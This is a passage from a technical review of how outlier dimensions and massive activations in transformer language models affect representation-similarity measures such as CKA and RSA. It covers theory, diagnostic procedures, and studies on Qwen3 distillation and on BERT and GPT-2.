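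$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\;\to\;\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$$

The first factor depends only on the group sizes. It equals 1 if half the points stay in place and approaches 0 as *S* becomes small. In the second factor, $\bar x_S$ is the average of the points in *S* in the original representation, and $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length over all points. This factor is large if *S* was already far from the overall average and close to 0 if *S* is a large random sample. The last factor is the square root of the participation ratio of *X*, its effective number of dimensions. The direction of the move does not appear in the formula.

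It also makes no difference which group moves. Centering removes the overall mean, so moving one group right is equivalent to moving the other left. *S* can therefore be a single point that ends up far from the rest.

Suppose that there are 10,000 points, that the single point has an average squared length, and that the participation ratio is 50. The limit is

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 1\times\sqrt{50}\approx 0.0007$$

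Moving one input in 10,000 far enough can thus reduce CKA from 1 to almost 0.

In the proof, the only difference between inputs that still matters in *Y* at very large distances is which group they belong to, so CKA measures how much of the structure of *X* consists of that same division. The product of the theorem's first two factors is the share of the variance in *X* that lies between the groups. The theorem does not imply that every large translation greatly lowers the score. If *X* already consisted mainly of two well-separated clusters and one of them moved, the limit could be close to 1.

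Davari and colleagues expect the limit to be small in practice, partly because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. This reason is weak because the theorem contains a ratio of squared lengths, which doesn't change when all activations shrink equally. Their argument from group size is stronger, at least for a single point in a large dataset.

### From outlying inputs to outlying dimensions

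Moving a group of points creates variance along the direction of the move. If a fraction $\rho$ stays in place and the rest move a distance *c*, the added variance is $\rho(1-\rho)c^2$, apart from a term that depends on where the groups started. If only one of *n* points moves, this is about $c^2/n$.

In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 768 dimensions of variance 1, moving one input by 1,000 units along the first dimension adds about 1,000²/10,000 = 100 to that dimension's variance. The dimension now looks like the outlier in the running example, although 9,999 of its 10,000 values are unchanged. CKA between the original layer and the modified one is about 0.26, close to the 0.27 that a noise dimension of the same variance produced.

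If the same input is extreme in both layers, the score rises instead. For two unrelated layers of this kind, moving the same input by 1,000 units in each raises their CKA from 0 to about 0.91. The input can move along a different dimension in each layer, because rotating either layer does not change CKA.

The required distance of 1,000 units is about 36 times the length of a typical input in this layer, which is about 28. The variance added by a single extreme input also shrinks as the number of inputs, *n*, grows, so the distance needed for a given effect increases with the square root of *n*. A larger sample therefore reduces the effect of a single extreme input, but not the effect of a dimension that varies widely on all inputs.

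The single moved input affects Pearson-based RSA on squared Euclidean distances more than it affects CKA. That input is very far from every other input, and these distances account for nearly all the variation in the RDM. In the example where only one layer changes, the correlation between the two RDMs falls close to 0, while CKA is 0.26. This is an extreme case of the heavy-tail effect described earlier, since a dimension whose variance comes from one input in 10,000 has a kurtosis of nearly 10,000.

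Later papers often cite Davari and colleagues as evidence about outlier dimensions, although the theorem concerns points. For example, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite them in *How Perturbations Propagate*, which compares language-model activations on clean and corrupted text, to explain why they delete the five highest-variance dimensions before computing CKA. The citation is reasonable insofar as moved points create high-variance directions, but the covariance formula applies more directly to dimensions that are large across many inputs. They also choose the five dimensions by their variance on clean text, so a dimension that became large only on corrupted text could remain in the comparison and lower the score.

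### Experiments with moved points

Davari and colleagues first tested the effect of translation on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from a similar cube centered 1.1 units away along the first dimension. They then moved the second cube in a random direction and compared the new arrangement with the original. The points within each cube kept their relative positions, and the two cubes remained separate.

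Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement. According to the covariance formula, CKA crosses 0.2 at a translation of about 11 units, less than the typical distance of 13 between two points in the same cube. Half the data thus has to move a far shorter distance than a single point does to lower CKA.

CKA with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel did not reliably avoid the problem. Under this kernel, two inputs count as similar if they are close together, and the bandwidth sets how close they must be. Davari and colleagues tried bandwidths of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 times the median distance between points. With the two wider bandwidths, the CKA score also fell below 0.2. With the narrowest bandwidth, the translation did not affect the score, but they found it much less informative in general because it captures only very local relationships.

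They also multiplied artificial data by random invertible matrices, and linear CKA fell to about 0 even when the matrix entries had a small mean and standard deviation. A dominant direction can explain this result too. If the entries have a nonzero mean, every output dimension contains a multiple of the sum of all the input dimensions. These contributions add up across the 1,000 outputs and can produce one direction with far more variance than the others.

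For a more realistic test, they used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. They took the activations of 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output and fitted a linear classifier to them, which classified about 91% of the images correctly. They then moved all the activations for one category in a direction that did not cross any of the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly dropped to 0, while the same linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both.

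Moving one image instead of a whole category also lowered CKA, but only at much greater distances. The plot extends to 5,000 units, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that the distance needed was relatively high. They still see it as a reason for doubt that one point among tens of thousands can influence CKA so much.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar test with perturbations that kept categories linearly separable. CKA declined steadily as the perturbation grew. A measure based on latent functional maps, which compare two spaces through their nearest-neighbor graphs, dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78. This suggests that a low CKA after such a change depends on what CKA measures and doesn't necessarily mean the categories have become harder to tell apart.

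How much these experiments matter for ordinary comparisons depends on whether networks undergo such changes without intervention. Davari and colleagues added the translations by hand, but they note that a network could easily produce one, and that the translation would not affect the next layer if that layer's weights were at right angles to the direction of the move. When they trained a network to produce a chosen pattern of CKA scores, it moved part of one category in much the same way, but that training directly rewarded changes to the scores. They write that some of the transformations may not occur in many applications and that they do not intend to cast doubt on CKA in general. They urge caution most strongly for models whose training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, such as pretrained models that researchers download.

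## Which outliers in transformer activations affect the score, and how can they be found?

An outlier affects linear CKA only through its variance across inputs. A coordinate with a value of 180 on every token therefore has no effect on the score, but one that is extreme on a single token and ordinary on the other 127 can get more than 90% of the weight. Whether an outlier matters depends on both the model and the tokens the researcher puts into the representation matrix.

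### Three patterns

Some dimensions vary widely across most tokens. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied two such dimensions in BERT base in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. These dimensions, 308 and 381, have the same index in every layer. The size of a token's activation in them correlates with the token's frequency in the training data much more strongly than it does in randomly chosen dimensions. Because ordinary tokens differ in frequency, their activations in these dimensions also differ, and centering doesn't remove that variation.

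Massive activations are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition, which requires the largest magnitude to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports average values at the first token of about −300 in Llama 3.1 8B, −1,211 in Llama 2 13B and −9,057 in Qwen2.5 7B. Centering does not remove these values if only some rows have them.

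The third pattern is a large value that hardly changes. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports that one dimension in the last layer of XLNet, an early language model, has a mean of 180. The other dimensions average −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large dimension were 180 on every token, centering would remove it completely.

Measures that skip the centering step would still count a dimension's mean. Suppose that in the 768-dimension example, every dimension has a variance of 1, and one has a mean of 10 while the rest have a mean of 0. If two such layers are otherwise unrelated, their CKA with centering is 0. Without centering, the formula uses average products instead of covariances, so that dimension contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the cross term. The score becomes 100²/(101² + 767), or 0.91.

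Cosine similarity has the same weakness, and so does RSA with cosine distance. Dimension *i* contributes $u_iv_i/(\|u\|\|v\|)$ to the cosine between two tokens' activation vectors *u* and *v*. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for about 99% of the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens.

Real dimensions can combine these patterns. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the dimension with a mean of 180 and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. The dimension must therefore have varied considerably too, and centering would not have removed its effect completely.

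### How a constant turns into variance

Massive activations are nearly constant across texts. When Owen and colleagues replaced them with averages computed on a different dataset, Mistral 7B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) stayed at 4.99. Setting them to zero raised it to about 26 million. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item at the start of the input in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced a massive activation there, and few did at later positions.

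Such a dimension causes a problem when the matrix mixes first tokens with ordinary ones. The first tokens then act like the moved points in the previous section. If a fraction *p* of the rows has the value *a* and the rest are near zero, the dimension's variance is about $p(1-p)a^2$. If the matrix contains only first tokens, the dimension is close to constant and centering removes most of it. Leaving first tokens out removes most of the extreme values, although periods and newlines can also have them.

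If texts are 128 tokens long and every token is included, *p* is 1/128, and a value of −300 produces a variance of about 698. Even a value of 113, barely above the threshold for a massive activation, gives an ordinary dimension in the running example a total variance of 100 and a CKA weight of 92.9%.

Averaging over the tokens of each text does not necessarily solve this. The average contains *a* divided by the text's length, so the dimension varies with length. For example, a value of −300 becomes −30 in a 10-token text and −7.5 in a 40-token text.

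Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved how strongly one row can dominate the table of activations for a single text. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's vector and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other vectors align with the first. The largest singular value then satisfies

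$$\sigma_1^2\;\ge\;M+\alpha R$$

The squared singular values sum to *M* + *R*, so when *M* is much larger than *R*, one direction accounts for nearly all of the total. The theorem concerns uncentered activations, but centering changes little here. If one row out of 128 is extreme and the others are near zero, subtracting the mean removes only 1/128 of *M*.

Outliers also depend on where in the model activations are measured. Transformers normalize each token's vector before passing it to the attention and feed-forward blocks. Sun and colleagues show that a common form of normalization, before its learned scaling, limits every coordinate to at most $\sqrt d$ in a layer of *d* dimensions. For a width of 4,096, that limit is 64, whereas values in the residual stream can reach the thousands. But the learned scaling that follows can also produce outliers. Raman and colleagues trace dimensions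 that are large across many tokens to these normalization steps.

### Where in the network they appear

Massive activations typically appear within the first few layers, keep roughly the same size through most of the network, and disappear near the end. Sun and colleagues identified the blocks responsible in several models. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and their results translate into layers as follows:

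| Model | Layers | Massive activations appear | Later layers cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the jump at layer 7 in the smaller Qwen3 4B.

Not every model follows this pattern. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, and they found that activation magnitudes rise with depth in Gemma 2 2B and some Gemma 3 models. In three earlier Gemma models, massive activations appeared only when the input began with a start token, a special marker placed before the text.

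Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured how concentrated the variance becomes in activations for words in English sentences. They counted the principal components needed to explain 50% and 90% of the variance, and each cell gives the two counts in that order.

| Model (dimensions) | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1,600) | 113 / 838 | 1 / 1 | 118 / 914 |
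| Pythia 6.9B (4,096) | 391 / 1,952 | 1 / 1 | 96 / 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (1,536) | 184 / 835 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 452 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2,304) | 216 / 1,129 | 8 / 794 | 11 / 611 |
| OLMo 2 7B (4,096) | 404 / 1,772 | 310 / 2,279 | 41 / 1,550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4,096) | 373 / 1,722 | 240 / 2,051 | 35 / 1,119 |

A component with at least 90% of the variance has at least 98.8% of the CKA weight. Its weight is lowest when a single other component holds the remaining 10%, which gives 0.9²/(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.988. For the first three models, CKA on these middle layers would therefore measure little besides one direction.

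The Llama row is surprising because Raman and colleagues measured a value of −300 in the same model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that the activations of the closely related Llama 3 8B were almost one-dimensional after the first layer. The entropy of their squared singular values fell to 0.02 bits, but stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits when the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start token was removed. Li and Subramani, by contrast, saw no activation above about 40 in Llama 3 8B, compared with about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

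The choice of tokens probably explains the difference. Li and Subramani recorded activations only at word positions. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a start token before the text, so no word is in first position. The tokenizers for Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia normally don't add one, so the first word of a sentence can have the massive activation. The sentences averaged 6.5 words, so first words would have been common in the data. Li and Subramani did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the same Llama layer can look one-dimensional or high-dimensional depending on whether the start token is included.

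### Why neighbouring layers share them

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a value that one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. Sun and colleagues found that the layers in between typically change the affected coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. The outlier therefore keeps almost the same value, in the same dimensions and at the same tokens, until a later layer cancels it.

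This is the shared-outlier case from the previous section. If a value of −300 at the first token of each 128-token text persists across two layers like those in the running example, their CKA is above 0.99, even if the layers are otherwise unrelated. But CKA is only about 0.04 between the last layer before the outlier appears and the first layer that has it, if the outlier is the only difference between them.

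Outliers of the first kind can also persist, as the constant indices in BERT suggest. But Puccetti and colleagues found that their correlation with token frequency changes with depth. It peaks in the middle layers for dimension 381 and in the early layers for dimension 308, so an outlier can keep the same index while its pattern of activity changes.

### Causes and alignment with coordinates

In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues trace massive activations to early feed-forward blocks that strongly amplify one input direction. In 7-billion-parameter models they trained, adding a second normalization step after each block lowered the largest value from 3,818 to 520 without worsening perplexity. They conclude that massive activations are a by-product of a common design. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) instead supports the view that they serve a function, because small models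 formed the outlier again inside a separate channel reserved for their answers.

There is better evidence that outliers align with single coordinates. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer had at least one value above 6 in magnitude. The kurtosis across the coordinates of a token's vector was far above 3, the value for a Gaussian, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They suspect the cause is the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes.

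### A diagnostic procedure

Because outliers align with coordinates, a researcher can look for them one dimension at a time. The first step is to center the representation matrix and compute the variance $v_i$ of each dimension. Dimension *i*'s share of the summed squared variance is

$$s_i=\frac{v_i^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

If the dimensions are uncorrelated, as in the 768-dimension example, $s_i$ is exactly the CKA weight, so the outlier's share is again 92.9%.

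Correlated dimensions require a second number, the participation ratio. It can be computed directly from the covariance matrix *C*:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i C_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2}$$

In the example, removing the outlier raises PR from about 70 to 767. With a limited number of inputs *n*, measured PR is too low because chance correlations enlarge its denominator. For roughly Gaussian data, 1/PR increases by about 1/*n*, so 1,000 inputs would give values near 65 and 434, still a large difference.

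The participation ratio does not change under rotation, so it can reveal a dominant direction that no single coordinate shows. If the example were randomly rotated, the average variance per dimension would be 1.13 and no coordinate would stand out much, but the ratio would still be 70 and CKA would be unchanged. If the first principal component's weight, $\lambda_1^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, is much larger than the largest $s_i$, the dominant direction is spread over several dimensions.

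Neither number measures how an outlier affects a particular comparison. To measure this, the researcher recomputes CKA without the *k* dimensions with the largest $s_i$, and then many times without *k* random dimensions. When comparing layers of one model, it makes sense to remove the same coordinates from both layers, including any that are outliers in only one. Two different models have no common coordinates, so the researcher removes the top *k* from each separately. Puccetti and colleagues used a similar control for task performance. Disabling BERT's two outlier dimensions lowered accuracy on a language-inference test from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random ones had no effect.

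Applied to the three cases from the previous section, with *k* = 1, the test gives:

| Comparison | All dimensions | Without the outlier | Without a random ordinary dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outlier, other dimensions unrelated | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Unrelated outliers, other dimensions identical | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 |
| One dimension ten times larger in one layer | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |

Testing one value of *k*, the number of dimensions removed, is not enough, because massive activations usually affect several dimensions at the same tokens. Suppose two dimensions both have the value 113 at first tokens in two otherwise unrelated layers, and CKA is 0.97. Removing one of the dimensions lowers CKA only to 0.91, which could suggest that outliers are not the problem, but removing both lowers it to 0. Plotting CKA against *k* = 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on avoids this mistake.

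The same test works for tokens. The squared length of each centered row, divided by the sum over all rows, gives that token's share of the total variance. If first tokens make up 0.8% of the rows and one dimension has the value 113 at those tokens, they account for 12% of the variance. The researcher then removes them from both matrices, centers again (because the extreme rows had shifted the means) and compares the new score with the score after removing the same number of random tokens. For two unrelated layers that share only this outlier, removing first tokens lowers CKA from 0.91 to 0, while removing random tokens leaves it near 0.91. If the outlier varies across all tokens, removing first tokens barely changes the score.

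Removing a few dimensions or tokens tests whether the CKA score depends on them. A large change in the score shows that it does, but the model may still use them.

### Ranking by size or by variance

Researchers often rank dimensions by mean absolute value to find outliers, but this can select the wrong ones for CKA. The table gives one dimension of each kind, in a layer where the other 767 each have a variance of 1 and a mean absolute value of 0.8.

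| Dimension | Mean absolute value | Variance | Share $s_i$ | Share without first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies widely on all tokens | 8.0 | 100 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 113 at first tokens, ordinary elsewhere | 1.7 | 100 | 92.9% | 0.13% |
| Close to 10 on every token | 10.0 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.13% |

Mean absolute value ranks the constant third dimension highest, although that dimension affects CKA no more than an ordinary one. It ranks the dimension with the massive activation lowest, because 127 of every 128 values there are ordinary. Root mean square has a similar problem, since a dimension's mean square is its squared mean plus its variance, and a large mean can therefore raise it even when the variance is low. Macocco and colleagues' median criterion would select the constant dimension and could miss the other two, whose medians are near zero. Rudman and colleagues' variance threshold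 would select those two and miss the constant dimension.

Results from GPT-2 show that the choice of ranking can matter. Timkey and van Schijndel ranked dimensions by their contribution to the average cosine similarity, which favours dimensions with large means. In the last layer, the top dimension supplied 76% of that average, but when they removed it, the remaining dimensions explained 82% of the variance in cosine similarity between pairs of tokens. Removing the top three lowered that figure to 23%. Much of the variation therefore came from the second and third dimensions, which had supplied only 13% and 8% of the average.

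## How much do scores for language models change when outliers are removed?

Only a few studies have tested this directly, and their results range from almost no change to almost total change. The most detailed test of CKA compares every layer of one language model with every layer of another, before and after deleting the largest 1% of dimensions. For RSA, the closest test measures the change in similarities between tokens within a single layer.

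### Every layer of two Qwen3 models

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the CKA test in *LastOPD*, a study of distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. In the method they examined, the student writes its own answers to math problems, and training pulls its activations toward the teacher's activations on the same text. They wanted to know whether CKA could determine which student layer should learn from which teacher layer.

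The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers of 2,048 dimensions, and the teacher was Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 2,560 dimensions. Yang and colleagues ran 200 texts of up to 512 tokens through both models, sampled the same token positions at every layer, and computed linear CKA for each of the roughly 1,000 pairs of student and teacher layers.

Before any distillation, CKA between the student and teacher averaged 0.98 across a large block of middle layers, although the student scored 24.5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and the teacher scored 82.9. The CKA score could still be right, since two models could represent a text similarly but differ in what they do with it.

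A clearer sign of trouble is that, within the block, a student layer matched many teacher layers about equally well. The best match for every student layer from 1 to 15 was teacher layer 6, and the last four student layers all matched teacher layer 34 or 35. A shared outlier would produce this pattern, and Shi and colleagues found that massive activations in Qwen3 4B jump at layer 7, very close to teacher layer 6.

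Yang and colleagues then removed the 1% of dimensions with the largest average size from each model, 20 from the student and 25 from the teacher. In the new heatmap, the best-matching layers moved closer to equal relative depth, but no student layer had its best match among teacher layers 16 to 26, and the match at the last layer was only 0.38. They write that this last match "remains weak", so the removal probably did not cause the low value.

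The paper does not give a new average for the middle block. Its clearest before-and-after numbers are for a different measure, the cosine similarity that the distillation method is designed to increase. The method reduces the teacher's activations to eight principal components and uses a linear map, fitted beforehand, to predict those eight values from the student's activations. Removing the large dimensions lowered the cosine similarity between the teacher's eight values and the predicted ones from 0.88 to 0.29 at the first training step.

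We can't use that drop to estimate how far CKA would fall, because a projection that keeps only eight principal components selects high-variance directions by design. The removed dimensions accounted for 43% of what Yang and colleagues call the projection's energy.

### Which dimensions the test removed

Yang and colleagues ranked dimensions by mean absolute activation over 64 texts of 512 tokens, averaging across all tokens and layers. All five models in their study had a few very large dimensions:

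| Model | Dimensions | Top 1% | Median dimension | Largest dimension | Largest ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2,048 | 20 | 159.6 | 7,567.0 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 25 | 36.4 | 2,079.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 40 | 53.6 | 4,448.4 | 83.0 |
| JustRL-1.5B | 1,536 | 15 | 48.0 | 1,532.2 | 31.9 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1,536 | 15 | 45.6 | 1,818.3 | 39.9 |

These ratios are not CKA weights, and a ranking by mean absolute value can miss dimensions that are extreme only at first tokens, as the previous section showed. Still, the heatmap changed when the dimensions were removed, so at least some of them must have varied a lot. Centering cancels constant dimensions, so removing only those would have had no effect.

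The averages also suggest that these dimensions are large on many tokens. If the student's largest dimension were extreme only at the first of 512 tokens, its value there would have to be about 3.9 million to produce an average of 7,567. Raman and colleagues measured only about 9,000 at the first token of Qwen2.5 7B. The masked heatmap could therefore still contain outliers confined to first tokens, if the sampled positions included first tokens.

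Yang and colleagues do not report a control that removes 20 and 25 random dimensions, but this matters little for the heatmap. Deleting 1% of the ordinary dimensions would barely change a score of 0.98, whether a few outliers determine the score or all the dimensions contribute equally. Removing smaller and larger numbers of dimensions would have been more useful, because it would show how many dimensions produce the block.

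Two closely related models, JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B, serve as a comparison. They have the same number of layers and dimensions, and they share 93% of their top dimensions. Their heatmap has a clear diagonal, with an average CKA of 0.983 between layers at the same depth. The same average for the Qwen3 pair is 0.684, which is lower than 0.98 because the diagonal also passes through early and late layers outside the block.

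Outliers therefore do not always hide the correspondence between layers. The diagonal is visible for the related pair, even though its largest dimensions are 32 and 40 times the median, not much below the 47 and 57 in the Qwen3 pair. But without a masked heatmap for the related pair, it is unclear how much of the 0.983 comes from the large dimensions the pair shares.

### Training without the large dimensions

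The distillation runs instead tested whether the large dimensions were distorting training. When the student learned only from the teacher's activations, its MATH-500 score rose from 25.4 to 46.2 in ten steps and then fell to 11.3 by step 62. The cosine between student and teacher kept rising slightly as the score fell, from 0.97 to 0.98. If a few large dimensions were inflating that cosine and distorting training, removing them from the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) should have helped.

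It made the student worse in every recipe that kept the activation loss on throughout:

| Training recipe | Score with all dimensions | Score with the top 1% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at all layers | 11.33 | 5.60 |
| Activations at all layers, plus the teacher's token predictions | 55.57 | 45.25 |
| Activations at the last layer, plus token predictions | 54.75 | 42.00 |
| LastOPD: same as above, but the activation loss fades out over ten steps | 59.72 | 59.35 |

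The heatmap shows that the large dimensions control the similarity score, while the training runs suggest that a student benefits from matching them. These results are compatible because a network can depend on a dimension having a particular value even if that value carries little information about the text. This fits the finding by Owen and colleagues that Mistral 7B kept working when they replaced its massive activations with averages, but not with zeros.

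The training results have another possible explanation. The loss is the squared distance between two vectors of length 1, which equals 2 minus twice their cosine, so it is 0.24 at a cosine of 0.88 and 1.42 at a cosine of 0.29. If the vectors were rescaled to length 1 after masking, the activation loss would start about six times larger relative to the loss on token predictions.

A stronger activation loss is harmful by itself. When Yang and colleagues multiplied its weight by 1,000 in the last-layer recipe, the final score dropped from 54.75 to 33.90. Some of the damage from masking could therefore come from the changed balance between the losses instead of the loss of useful dimensions. They don't report a masked run with a smaller weight on the activation loss, which would help separate the two effects, or a run with random dimensions masked. Each result comes from a single training run.

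Choosing the layer pairs by CKA did not prevent the collapse either. Yang and colleagues paired each student layer with its best match in the raw heatmap, and the student peaked near 50 at step 10 before collapsing by step 20. This result counts against using raw CKA to pair layers. They ran the experiment before finding the massive activations, and they report no run with the masked heatmap that would show whether it works better.

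Two other measurements suggest that layers at equal depth do partly different work. The first decodes each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. The teacher's decoded predictions almost never matched its final output until 63% of the way through the network, while the student's began to match gradually from layer 12. The second trains a linear classifier to recover an intermediate sum from the activations. The classifier reached 94% accuracy by layer 9 of the teacher and passed 80% by layer 7 of the student. Both models compute the sum early, so some of their similarity is probably real, but they differ in when the answer can be decoded as a token.

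Removing the outliers also does not make CKA a measure of ability. After distillation, the masked CKA between the last layers of student and teacher was 0.570 for a student trained only on token predictions and 0.546 for the LastOPD student, which scored 5.55 points higher on MATH-500. Both values are higher than the 0.38 measured before training, though that measurement may have used different texts. Training with a loss close to an RSA score, which matched the two models' tables of cosine similarities between token positions, gave a score of 46.23, compared with 53.77 for the corresponding recipe with the ordinary activation loss.

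### Similarities between tokens in one layer

Timkey and van Schijndel tested the similarities between pairs of inputs, from which RSA is calculated. They took 500,000 random pairs from a sample of 85,000 Wikipedia tokens and computed each pair's similarity in every layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions. They then deleted the top one, three or five dimensions, recomputed the similarities and correlated the new values with the old.

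This correlation is a Pearson-based RSA score between a layer and the same layer without a few of its dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel report its square, the share of variance in the original similarities that the remaining dimensions explain. They ranked dimensions by contribution to the average cosine when testing cosine similarity, and by variance when testing Euclidean distance.

| Model and layer | Cosine, one removed | Cosine, three removed | Euclidean, one removed | Euclidean, three removed |
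|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 5 | 0.872 | 0.719 | 0.993 | 0.159 |
| GPT-2, layer 9 | 0.921 | 0.490 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 | 0.909 | 0.333 |
| BERT, layer 5 | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.990 | 0.989 |

The table leaves out some published values that look like copying errors. The Euclidean results for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to their cosine results, and the results for five deleted dimensions are identical to those for three in every transformer layer.

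In layer 11 of BERT, cosine similarities computed without one of the 768 dimensions explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original similarities. The RSA score between the full and reduced layers is therefore only about 0.21 in magnitude, even though they share 767 dimensions. In Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector, similarities computed without the top dimension still explained 99.8% of the variance.

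The effect of removing an outlier depends on the distance measure. In layers 5 and 12 of BERT, deleting one dimension greatly changed cosine similarities but hardly affected Euclidean distances. BERT's top dimension contributed 81% of the average cosine similarity in layer 5. The difference between the measures is probably due to the deleted dimension's mean, which affects cosine similarity but not Euclidean distance or linear CKA. The cosine result for those layers therefore overstates how much an outlier would affect CKA or Euclidean RSA.

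In GPT-2's middle layers, by contrast, cosine similarity was fairly robust, but deleting the three highest-variance dimensions destroyed almost all of the original pattern of Euclidean distances. Deleting only the highest-variance dimension had almost no effect, so a test that removed just one dimension would have missed the problem.

First tokens probably explain this. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs of tokens at other positions. Because the inputs were 128 tokens long, about 1.6% of random pairs contain exactly one first token. If several dimensions have extreme values at first tokens, those pairs stay far apart until all of these dimensions are removed.

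Timkey and van Schijndel also checked whether the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity matter to the models. They set each dimension to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dominant dimensions had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch between dominance and influence was smaller in BERT, and Puccetti and colleagues found that disabling two of BERT's outlier dimensions seriously reduced its accuracy on a language task. A dimension that dominates a similarity score may therefore matter a lot to the model or hardly at all.

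### Agreement with human judgments

To check whether the changed scores were better, Timkey and van Schijndel compared the models' similarities with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences to get one vector per word, then measured the rank correlation between the vectors' cosine similarities and the ratings.

Standardization, which gives every dimension a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, improved agreement with people in every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT. With the original activations, the final layers agreed poorly with people, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that these layers lose general information about word meaning. But after standardization, later layers agreed with people about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better.

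Only part of this improvement is relevant to CKA, because CKA already subtracts the mean, and that step alone produced large gains in most layers. It did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still dominated because of their variance. Those layers are the best evidence in the study that unequal variances can hide information that people recognize as meaning. However, the ratings cover only word similarity, and the study did not test whether standardization makes two models' RDMs more similar.

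### A study in which the order hardly changed

He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, found much smaller effects. They studied whether models represent the meaning of English and Portuguese noun compounds such as "eager beaver". In one test, they replaced the compound in a sentence with a synonym and computed the cosine between the two versions. They then standardized the activations, recomputed the cosines and measured the rank correlation between the old and new values.

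There were 40 correlations, one for each combination of five transformer models, two languages, two kinds of sentence, and two levels of comparison (the whole sentence or only the compound). Of these, 38 were above 0.85 and 31 were above 0.9. The lowest was 0.65, for LLaMA2 on whole English sentences with an uninformative context. LLaMA2's correlation was 0.875 for only the compounds in those sentences, and 0.96 for whole English sentences from natural text.

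He and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and do not explain the low value. A narrow range of similarities is not enough to explain it, because in the same condition a multilingual version of DistilBERT produced similarities with almost the same average and spread as LLaMA2's, but their order was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.908. The description of the method is also inconsistent, as the main text reports standardizing the three most dominant dimensions, while the appendix describes standardizing all dimensions.

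The high correlations are compatible with the large effects that Timkey and van Schijndel found. He and colleagues compared two sentences that were identical except for one compound, so the sentences shared most of their tokens, including any first token or final period. The outlier dimensions would therefore have had similar values in both sentences. Timkey and van Schijndel compared random tokens, only some of which had extreme values in those dimensions.

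Rank correlation also ignores changes in the values. In natural English sentences, the average cosine before standardization was between 0.97 and 0.996 for the five models, and it was almost as high when a random word replaced the compound. Standardization could lower all these cosines substantially without changing their order. He and colleagues do not report the averages after standardization, so their result supports only the claim that the ranking of compounds was mostly stable.

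### First tokens in averaged activations

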